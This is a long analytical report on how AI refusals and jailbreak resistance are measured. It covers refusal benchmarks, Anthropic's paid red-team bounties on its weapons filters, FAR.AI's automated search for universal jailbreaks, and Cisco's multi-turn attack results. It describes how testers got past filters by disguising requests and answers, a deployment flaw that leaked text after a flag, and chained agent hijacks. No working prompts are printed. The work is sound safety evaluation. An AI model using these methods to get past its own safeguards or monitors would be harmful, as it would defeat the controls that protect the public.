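Earlier benchmarks mostly based their categories on companies' terms of service, and those that Tseng and colleagues could count covered between 5 and 13 types of crime. One had more than 20 questions about bombs, some nearly identical. Of the 76 types of crime in LJ-Bench, 41 were largely absent from earlier tests, which shows how much a list can miss when people write down whatever harms come to mind.

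Tseng and colleagues ran several published jailbreaks against 16 models and had another model score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Crimes missing from earlier benchmarks consistently scored higher than those already covered, and embezzlement was among the highest under five attacks. Developers may have trained their models mainly on the harms that existing benchmarks test, though the study didn't examine this. Most of the models are old, including GPT-3.5 and the first Gemini models, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about current systems.

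A penal code covers many subjects but isn't a list of what models refuse. It leaves out legal subjects that a developer has chosen to block (card tricks, in the running example), and much of the dual-use biology in BioTIER is lawful research. Its coverage is also shallow: LJ-Bench has about eight questions per crime on average, while BioTIER has 398 dangerous prompts on biology alone. Laws differ between countries too, which Tseng and colleagues partly address by matching their categories to Canadian, Chinese and United Nations provisions.

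### One model's refusals don't describe another's

The benchmarks suggest that an auditor who extracted a full list of one model's refusals would find it a poor guide to another's. By the seven-in-ten standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 384 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 19. Cautious models tend to refuse almost everything that laxer models refuse, so a list from Sonnet 4.6 would include most of DeepSeek's refusals, along with hundreds of prompts that DeepSeek answers. A list from DeepSeek would miss nearly all of Sonnet's refusals.

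Models with similar overall refusal rates can refuse different kinds of prompts. On RefusalBench, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the tasks that involved writing scripts to analyse biological data. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused fewer than half of those tasks, although all three refused more prompts overall than GPT-5.5.

The set of questions a model refuses can also change between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved almost exactly like Opus 4.5 on RefusalBench, but Opus 4.7 refused 23 more of the 141 prompts and still refused all the earlier ones. Refusal rates can also change while a model's name stays the same. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter. GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok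 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8's held steady. All four models, including Gemini, answered about as many harmless biology prompts as before. LatchBio, one of the companies behind the agent benchmark, reports that the current version of Grok 4.6 did much better on that test than earlier versions of the same model.

Refusal rates can also depend on the phrasing of a model's standing instructions, the text it reads before a conversation begins. Weidener and colleagues reran 36 of their prompts on five models under four different sets of these instructions. Refusal rates for the two Claude models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points. For the other three models, they moved by between 26.7 and 86.7 points, mostly because one set of instructions told the model to refuse when in doubt.

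In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) tested five small models and found an extreme case in Google's Gemma 4 E2B, which refused 65 of 75 biology prompts in its usual chat format but none without that format. To measure how deep a refusal goes, DeLeeuw compared each reply with activity inside the model. A refusal counts as shallow if features linked to hazardous content stay active while the model declines. The idea is interesting, but the measure isn't ready to use. DeLeeuw developed it at a weekend hackathon and tuned it on the same 75 prompts used to test it, and it ranked the risk levels in reverse order on differently worded prompts.

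### Plain questions and attacks

BioTIER, RefusalBench and the agent benchmark don't include attempts to talk a model out of a refusal, so someone interested in jailbreaks could reasonably object that they measure the wrong thing. Marshall and colleagues themselves warn that a model with a high score could still give way to a jailbreak, a longer conversation or a question in another language. Results from LJ-Bench, which does use attacks, support the warning. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini were the most resistant of the GPT models tested, yet both scored close to 5 out of 5 for harmfulness once an automated attacker could keep revising its request.

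A refusal rate shows how much a jailbreak could unlock, but not how hard the model is to jailbreak. Suppose an attack gets a model to answer 380 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 already answers 379 when asked plainly, so the attacker would gain one answer, compared with 366 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers 14. A study that reported only the 95% coverage would make both attacks look equally impressive. Testers can avoid this by first asking every question plainly, several times, and counting only the ones that the model refused.

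## Paid testers against a short list of forbidden questions

Someone running a benchmark asks a question in plain words and records the refusal. An attacker would keep trying, so companies pay outsiders to do the same, a practice called red teaming. In the version that comes closest to testing systematic extraction, companies give testers a short list of forbidden questions and pay them for one strategy that gets every question answered. A grader then compares each answer with one from an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues described this design in January 2025 after using it to test Anthropic's filters.

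### Why one strategy has to work on everything

Sharma and colleagues considered an attacker without scientific training who wants a model's help to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They argue that a model gives such a person serious help only if it meets three conditions. It must reliably provide accurate information, because a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. It must help with the vast majority of the separate questions that come up. And its answers must be detailed, correct and specific, since general knowledge won't get a novice through a technical procedure.

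They base their definition of a universal jailbreak on these conditions. The attack must work reliably, cover the vast majority of questions in a subject, and draw out highly detailed and specific answers. Anyone with a universal jailbreak can use the protected model as if it had no safeguards. A beginner with only a narrow jailbreak might learn from the card-trick chatbot how to mark a deck but still not know enough to perform the trick.

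The three conditions describe novices, though. An expert who is stuck at one step can use a single answer and knows enough to check it. A system could therefore pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still help some of the people most able to do harm.

### How the grading works

Sharma and colleagues first put each question to unguarded models. A language model wrote a rubric for each question from the information that commonly appeared in the answers. A second model graded each tester's answer by how much of the rubric it contained. This grader could understand French, so translation alone didn't hide an answer's content. The team then compared the score with the unguarded models' average.

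If the unguarded chatbot supplies eight elements of a card trick's rubric on average, an answer with four has half the detail, which was the bar for payment in Anthropic's programme, and an answer with eight has full detail. The bar is lower when the unguarded model can supply less. If it supplied only two elements on average, an answer with one would pass, even though neither answer would be much use to a magician. A pass therefore shows that the safeguards failed to withhold information the model could supply, but that information may be limited.

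### Ten questions in the first programme

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including professors, experienced language model testers and keen newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, which they define as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filters at least three times.

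The testers got ten questions about weapons, which the team chose so that the answers would not be dangerous to release. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. They also had help a real attacker wouldn't get. Anthropic explained how the system was built, and for most of the programme it told testers which of their answers had passed and let them try once more.

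The team estimated the effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours testers reported. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per active tester. The paper's "over 3,000 hours" is therefore a cautious figure, though self-reports may still have inflated the estimates.

None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered at half the detail, and nine got more than six answered at that level. At full detail, no report got more than five answered, and the most successful tester got six across all their reports. The combined count matters because a real attacker would also switch between jailbreaks.

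The questions differed a lot in difficulty. When an answer needed half the detail to count as a success, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. If Anthropic had picked ten questions like the easiest one, the same filters might have looked much weaker. Sharma and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would really need answered, but the results would still depend on who chooses the questions.

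One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a flaw in how Anthropic had deployed the filters, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the output filter had flagged a reply as harmful. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a breach, because the filter had made the right call. That is fair if the aim is to judge the filter, but it makes no difference to an attacker which component let the text out.

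Other testing has found similar weak points. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which the company activates extra safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the agent's security and found two new flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Combined with an attack that hijacked the agent, the flaws could give an attacker control of the computer it was using, with a success rate of about 50%. The combined attack used ordinary software bugs to get past several AI-based protections, but it wasn't aimed at extracting forbidden answers.

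### How much the 2025 result supports

The testers got their best results mostly because of how answers were graded. Sharma and colleagues found that the strongest reports either reworded a question until it looked harmless or drew out very long answers, which earned rubric points simply by covering more. They believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. If so, the filters worked somewhat better than the counts imply.

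A follow-up experiment fits this reading. The team took a random tenth of the testers' prompts and ran them against several versions of the system, again counting an answer with half the detail as a success:

| Version of the model | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unguarded | about 16% |
| Trained to refuse, no filters | about 14% |
| Plus a filter on the user's message | 2% |
| Plus a filter on the reply | 0.5% |

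Most of the protection clearly came from the filters, since refusal training alone stopped very little. But the first row is odd, because about 84% of the prompts would have failed even against a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to testers changing the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. A good part of those thousands of hours therefore went into prompts that could not have extracted the answer from any model.

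The tested filters also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a commercial product. The team later built a version with the same weapons rules that refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and let through even fewer of the replayed prompts. This is encouraging, but testers had written those prompts to beat a different system, and nobody had attacked the new one directly.

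The testers' pay is another limit. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Testers earned the reward for an answer once it reached half the detail, so they had no financial reason to push further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

They also used the result for a rough estimate of risk. They picture a weapons project as a chain of steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, taken from the best tester's six out of ten, and a 40% chance of partial information. With ten steps, the chance of a detailed answer at every step is

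0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 1 in 165. With twenty steps it is about 1 in 27,000. The team presents the model as an illustration, and it relies heavily on treating the steps as independent and equally hard. A person who fails at one step can try another jailbreak or look in a textbook, and partial information may be enough for the easy steps, so the real odds could be a good deal better for the attacker.

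### Eight questions and four sets of filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes further rounds of paid testing at Anthropic on four successive sets of filters. The testers now had eight questions, all about the same kinds of weapon, and the maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. The team counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got at least six of the eight answered at half the detail.

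That is a lower threshold than the one behind the 2025 headline. Six out of eight is 75%, so any report in the first programme that got eight of its ten questions answered would have met it, and nine reports got seven or more. A universal jailbreak is defined as one that gets answers to "the vast majority" of questions, yet Sharma and colleagues concluded that none had emerged because nobody got all ten answered. The phrase "no universal jailbreak" therefore doesn't show how close the testers came.

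The four sets of filters differ in what they inspect. The oldest set reads the user's message and the model's reply separately. Testers beat it by disguising the request, the answer or both, so that neither looked harmful alone. The exchange classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it.

Reading everything this way takes a lot of compute, so the two-stage version sends all traffic through a small filter and passes only the suspicious part, about 10%, to a larger one. The final version replaces the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the activity inside the guarded model. The probe adds almost no compute because the model already produces that activity when it writes its reply. For the roughly 5.5% of exchanges that the probe flags, the system combines its score with the larger filter's. The combination works well because the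 probe and the larger filter tend to make different mistakes. The probe's scores matched the larger filter's less closely than the small filter's scores did.

| Filters | Queries from testers | Serious breaches | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, message and reply read separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
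| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail, but outside experts found some | 0.036% |
| Final, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

For the older filters and the exchange classifier, "universal" means that one attack got all eight questions answered at half the detail. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each of the four universal attacks on the older filters, and 100 hours finding the one on the exchange classifier. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing the final version, they found one serious breach, which took 30 hours, and no attack that was universal in this sense. The final version uses about 3.5% as much computing power as the older filters.

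The older filters have the same general design as the prototype that nobody fully beat in the first programme. The results most likely differ because the older filters were less strict, refusing fewer than one in a thousand ordinary requests, while the first prototype refused almost half. The rewards were also larger, and testers had had more time to learn how such filters fail. The studies don't separate these causes, but the 2025 result evidently didn't carry over to a version that Anthropic could offer to the public.

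The rows of the table aren't cleanly comparable with each other either. The filters guarded different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest, Opus 4 for the next two and Sonnet 4.5 for the final version. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because the filters determine most of a system's resistance. But for the last two rounds, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, and gave testers the retired questions along with their rubrics. It added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail, which addresses the complaint that testers had no reason to go beyond half.

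To allow for the different amounts of testing, the team divides the breaches by the number of queries. This gives about 0.019 breaches per thousand queries for the older filters, about 0.009 for the exchange and two-stage versions, and 0.005 for the final one. But the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. Testers in the final round made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, about one every half a minute, so some were probably running scripts. A script that sends thousands of hopeless variations lowers the breach rate without making the filters any better. A later section examines whether 2 breaches differ reliably from 13.

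### The experts outside the programme

Testers in the bounty sent the two-stage version 569,000 queries, and no single jailbreak got it to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

This is probably the most informative result in either paper. The universal jailbreaks existed during the bounty, so its failure to find them reflected who had taken part. Cunningham and colleagues don't name the experts, but they thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

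It also changes how to read the final version's record, which is better than the two-stage version's but comes from the same kind of programme. Without evidence that the same experts, with the same tools and as much time, attacked the final version and failed, the 1,736 hours of paid testing show only that the filters hold against the sort of person who joins a bounty programme. That group may well include most would-be attackers but not the most capable ones.

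Unlike criminals, bounty testers also had permission, and many carried on after triggering the filters repeatedly. An ordinary user who kept triggering a weapons filter might lose their account or face stricter treatment. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A jailbreak that works from a tester's account might therefore fail from a flagged one.

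Some real attackers would avoid the filters altogether. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. A bounty on Fable's filters doesn't test whether someone could get a false application approved or steal an approved user's login.

### Results on current models

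The models in these two studies are now several generations old, and companies test newer ones with a mixture of bounties, outside experts and automated searches. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI opened a bounty on GPT-5.5's biology safeguards the day it published the model's system card, which describes its safety testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI clearly took the search seriously, but these hours can't be compared with the hours people spend on a bounty, because a person thinking about an attack and a chip generating variations are doing different work.

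OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long conversations. It cited internal and external testing, and it reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the two GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted what the models refuse after seeing these "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for saying so plainly but considers the problem only partly fixed.

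Before the release, SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with biology safeguards removed, which a bounty on the finished product can't do. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied variants with all safeguards on, with the separate biology filters off, and with no biology safeguards. One test asks an agent to help get around the safety screening that DNA suppliers carry out on orders. Every variant with full safeguards refused every request. With the filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same condition.

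So the filters were producing nearly all the refusals, and anyone testing only the finished product would have seen 100% refusal both before and after the model's own refusals disappeared. The gap would matter if an attacker got past the filters, and for customers whose filters OpenAI switches off. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request with the filters off. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. In this test it asked forbidden questions directly and didn't look for universal jailbreaks, so the result is little evidence of how long a skilled attacker would need.

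Government institutes do similar work with more access than the public has. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had red-teamed its safeguards against biological misuse with government partners. It also said that its work with the US and UK institutes, including quickly fixing the problems they found, had strengthened its products.

Another difficulty is agreeing on what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it by prompting. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. When a jailbreak is announced on social media, each side can apply its own definition. A fixed list of questions and a rubric would settle much of the dispute, since both sides could check how many answers passed.

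The bounty results don't transfer directly to Fable either. The final filters in Cunningham and colleagues' paper refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a session can hold many queries and Fable's figure includes cybersecurity. Still, Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filter to catch even some harmless requests, so it was probably harder to get past than the filters Cunningham and colleagues tested.

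Anthropic has been loosening it since. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still blocks most biology research tasks, but early testing showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. This is plausible, since the final filters in the 2026 paper refused less ordinary traffic than the oldest ones and had a lower breach rate. But the first filters had no recorded breaches until Anthropic made them lenient enough to use, and only new attacks on Fable 5.2 itself could show whether the same has happened here.

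## Automated testing of many attacks on many questions

Bounty results depend on who takes part and what they think of trying, which makes it hard to compare companies' safeguards. An automated test avoids this problem by sending every model the same attacks and questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the research non-profit FAR.AI, is probably the largest public test of this kind. It scored each attack by its coverage of a fixed list of forbidden questions.

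### The list of 360 requests

The target set has 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests in each domain are technical and ask for specific information that is dangerous in itself, without mentioning any bad intention. The other half are less technical and plainly harmful. For the card-trick chatbot, a technical request might ask where the bottom card goes at each step of a particular false shuffle, and a plainly harmful one might ask how to cheat friends with a marked deck.

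The team used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write 15 candidate technical requests for each of 30 subdomains. Other open-weight models rated the candidates, because commercial models often refused to, and the team kept six per subdomain. Two outside specialists then judged whether each request made scientific sense, how clearly it served a harmful purpose, and whether someone could pass it off as an innocent question. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure may have an ordinary industrial use. No specialists reviewed the other half of the test set, the plainly harmful requests.

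The team also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any reply passed the grading. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. The models would therefore have refused nearly everything the attacks extracted if asked without a jailbreak. That isn't true of BioTIER's list for permissive models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered almost all of it when asked plainly.

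### Screening 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include role-play, false claims of authority and ways of disguising text. Combining them gives more than 100 million possible attacks. The team tested 1,500 attacks on each model. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 by hand. Each attack is a template into which any request can be inserted, and some include a scripted follow-up message.

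Sending every request with every attack would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team tested attacks in three stages, separately for each domain. They first tried each attack on eight requests from a domain and kept it if the model answered at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests and kept it if the model answered at least 12. Attacks that passed both stages were tried on all 72 requests, and the team called an attack universal in that domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of them (54).

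The early stages probably discard few of the attacks the team was looking for. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight, while one that works on 25% has about an 11% chance. This assumes the grader marked the answers correctly, which it often didn't.

Anthropic also used a 75% threshold in its later bounty rounds, but only to identify serious breaches. It reserved "universal" for attacks that got all eight questions answered. FAR.AI's standard is lower in that respect, but it uses 72 questions rather than eight, so one or two lucky answers matter much less.

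### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one of the five domains. The two models for which the team found no universal jailbreak are not unusual for their developers, since it also found none for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

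Expertise helped a lot on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But both methods succeeded most in the same places, so the expert seems to have made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to any model, and Timm and colleagues think tailored attacks would find more weaknesses.

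FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds the counts together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Distinct" here means only that each jailbreak is a different combination of techniques. The red-teamer reused favourite techniques in many of the 500 attacks, so a developer might be able to stop many of them with one fix.

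The dollar figures need the same caution. The averages in the table are what the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The technical report also estimates the cost for an attacker who tries random attacks one by one and stops at the first that works, with an allowance for near-duplicates. That estimate is $206 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, or $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first screen. All three figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the work of building it.

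The order of the models is much more reliable than the prices. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remained the most expensive to jailbreak, and Grok 4.5 the cheapest, when the team varied its assumptions one at a time, including moving the threshold for "universal" between 60% and 90%. For Fable 5 and Sol, $14,200 is a lower bound derived from the number of failed attacks, as the next section explains. The security vendor F5 also put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last when it added them to its monthly ranking in August (*Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026)).

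### Biology was harder than the other domains

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that failed badly in other domains. With expert guidance, the team had found ten for Grok 4.3, the previous version of Grok. It found none for Grok 4.5, although that model was about as weak as Grok 4.3, or weaker, in the other four domains.

This pattern suggests that developers have put most of their effort into biology. The table shows the share of technical requests that a company's filters rejected outright when the team asked them plainly, and the estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak by random search.

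| Domain | Grok 4.5: rejected by filter | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: rejected by filter | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 38.9% | $102 | 2.8% | $307 |
| Biological | 80.6% | over $14,200 | 97.2% | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Both companies evidently had a biology filter in front of the model and little or nothing in most other domains. But a filter that rejects plain requests may not stop disguised ones. Grok's filter rejected over a third of the technical chemical requests, yet chemistry was still Grok's easiest domain to break. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters rejected only 2.8% of those requests up front, but none of the 1,500 attacks was universal against it.

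The zeros for biology mean that no attack passed the 75% threshold, but some attacks may still have gotten biology answers. An attack that got 50 of the 72 requests answered, or 69%, would count the same as one that got none. For an attacker who needs only a few particular answers, that difference could matter more than whether the attack passed the threshold.

The result for Fable 5 also predates a change to the model's filters. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July 2026, and its filters rejected all 360 requests when the team asked plainly. Anthropic loosened the biology filter the following month, so the July result doesn't show how the newer filter would have done.

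### How much a universal jailbreak extracts

The team judged answers with a rubric for each request, built in much the same way as in Anthropic's bounties. To make each rubric, it collected ten answers from the jailbroken DeepSeek model, identified the pieces of information they contained, and kept only the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then graded each reply from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and what share of the harmful pieces it contained. To count, a reply had to score at least 0.75 on compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on harmful content.

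These thresholds set a minimum for what a universal jailbreak recovers. It must get at least 75% of the requests in a domain answered, with at least half of the listed elements in each answer:

0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375

So an attack can count as universal and extract only 37.5% of the listed content. Suppose FAR.AI had written 72 questions for the card-trick chatbot, each with a rubric of ten elements. An attack that extracted five elements on each of 54 questions would count as universal with 270 of the 720 elements. The other 18 questions might include the tricks that an attacker most wanted.

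The actual share will usually be higher, because many answers contain more than half of the elements and some failed answers contain a few. The calculation also gives every request equal weight, regardless of its rubric's length.

The 37.5% is a share of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote in ten tries, because the rubrics came from its answers. FAR.AI requires half of a list pooled from ten answers, which is probably a harder test than Anthropic's requirement of half of an unguarded model's average answer. But dangerous information in Grok's answer would earn no credit if it was missing from DeepSeek's answers, and an answer that repeated DeepSeek's mistakes would earn full marks. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate. A later section discusses accuracy.

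### What the grader missed

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand to check the automatic grader. The grader agreed with them on 89% of the replies, and most of its mistakes were missed jailbreaks. It rejected 23.6% of the replies they judged to be successful jailbreaks, but accepted only 2.3% of those they judged to be failures. It did worst on biology, where it missed 20 of 60 successful jailbreaks.

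The missed successes make the models look safer than they were. False positives have the opposite effect, but they were rare outside chemistry, where the rate was 7.6%. Some of the disagreement between the human labellers and the grader probably comes from their different standards. The labellers asked whether a reply gave specific, usable guidance, while the grader also required the reply to meet half of the rubric, so a short but useful answer could pass the labellers and fail the grader.

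If the grader missed a third of real successes, an attack that got all 72 biology requests answered would score about 48, below the 54 needed to count as a universal jailbreak. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because a very strong attack should produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise, and ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass in biology with this grader. The estimated miss rate is also uncertain, since it rests on only 60 replies and its 95% interval runs from 23% to 46%. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in other areas.

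The true miss rate may be higher than 23.6%. The rate fell from 28.5% when the team rechecked, without seeing the earlier verdicts, the 84 replies on which the grader and the labellers had disagreed. The team didn't recheck the replies on which the two had agreed, so the review could remove apparent errors but not find new ones.

The other is how the team chose the sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it picked about equal numbers of replies that the grader had passed and failed. People judged 58 of the 206 failed replies (28%) to be real successes. In a random search most attempts fail, so failed replies would greatly outnumber passed ones, and the successes hidden among them would make up a larger share of all real successes.

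The check can't give a miss rate for the strongest models, because the team labelled 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks. This is some evidence that the zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reflect good safeguards more than bad grading.

### Attacks that adapt to the target

The test leaves out what Timm and colleagues call dynamic attacks, in which a program sends a prompt, reads the response, and revises the prompt until something works. These attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. But they cost much more because each one needs its own search, and running them on 360 requests and several models would have been too expensive.

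FAR.AI's counts are therefore lower bounds on each model's vulnerability. A model with 63 known universal jailbreaks may have more, and a patient attacker with a better method may still break a model with none, as outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage filters. A later section describes an adaptive attack that researchers tested on 25 biology prompts.

Timm and colleagues sent their attacks as plain messages through each company's developer interface, with no tools or files. Agents that search the web or run code may have other weaknesses, such as the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT agent.

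### Cisco's success rates

News coverage in July 2026 was much bleaker. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, had bypassed biological weapons safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It also reported attack success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models. If Cisco could get past Claude in five turns, it seems odd that FAR.AI couldn't find a universal jailbreak for it.

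Separating the two Cisco results removes much of the difference. The five-turn finding comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* describes without giving any success rates. The range almost certainly comes from a report that Cisco published two months earlier, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 models and found success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Those rates cover every kind of harm in the test, including murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, so 88% isn't a success rate for questions about biological weapons. It is also the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, not for any of the three chatbots in the Journal's story.

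Cisco sent each model it tested 2,006 single prompts, then ran 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could react to refusals. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.7% of the single prompts and 24.7% of the conversational attacks succeeded. The rates were 2.2% and 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 18.1% and 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, argues in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) that single-prompt scores show "how a model performs in scenarios that attackers don't use".

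That is a fair criticism of many benchmarks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the conversational attacks better than the single prompts. About 34% of the single prompts succeeded against Nova 2 Lite, compared with only 7.9% of the conversational attacks. An attacker who can hold a conversation could always open with the single prompt, so extra turns alone can't make a model safer, and the two tests must have used attacks of different strength.

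Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its conversational rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level, which Timm and colleagues say generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

Cisco and FAR.AI count different things, so their results can differ and both be correct. Cisco's rate is the share of separate attacks that succeeded. FAR.AI counts how many of 72 requests one fixed attack unlocks. Suppose testers hold 500 conversations with the card-trick chatbot, each aimed at one trick, and 80 succeed because the tester found the right argument for that trick. Cisco's measure would give 16%, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 4.6. If no single argument worked for most of the tricks, FAR.AI's measure would give zero universal jailbreaks.

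Conversely, a single phrase might make every trick work on a chatbot, and the chatbot would still score well on Cisco's measure if no tester thought to use that phrase.

The studies also cover different subjects. FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks, where companies concentrate their strongest filters, while Cisco's categories include many that companies guard less heavily. Conley and Chang deliberately picked difficult prompts and warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use. They used about five attacks per model in each harm category, which is too few to estimate any one model's rate for biology. They used the success labels in Cisco's data without judging the replies again, so there is no error rate to compare with FAR.AI's. No model appears in both studies.

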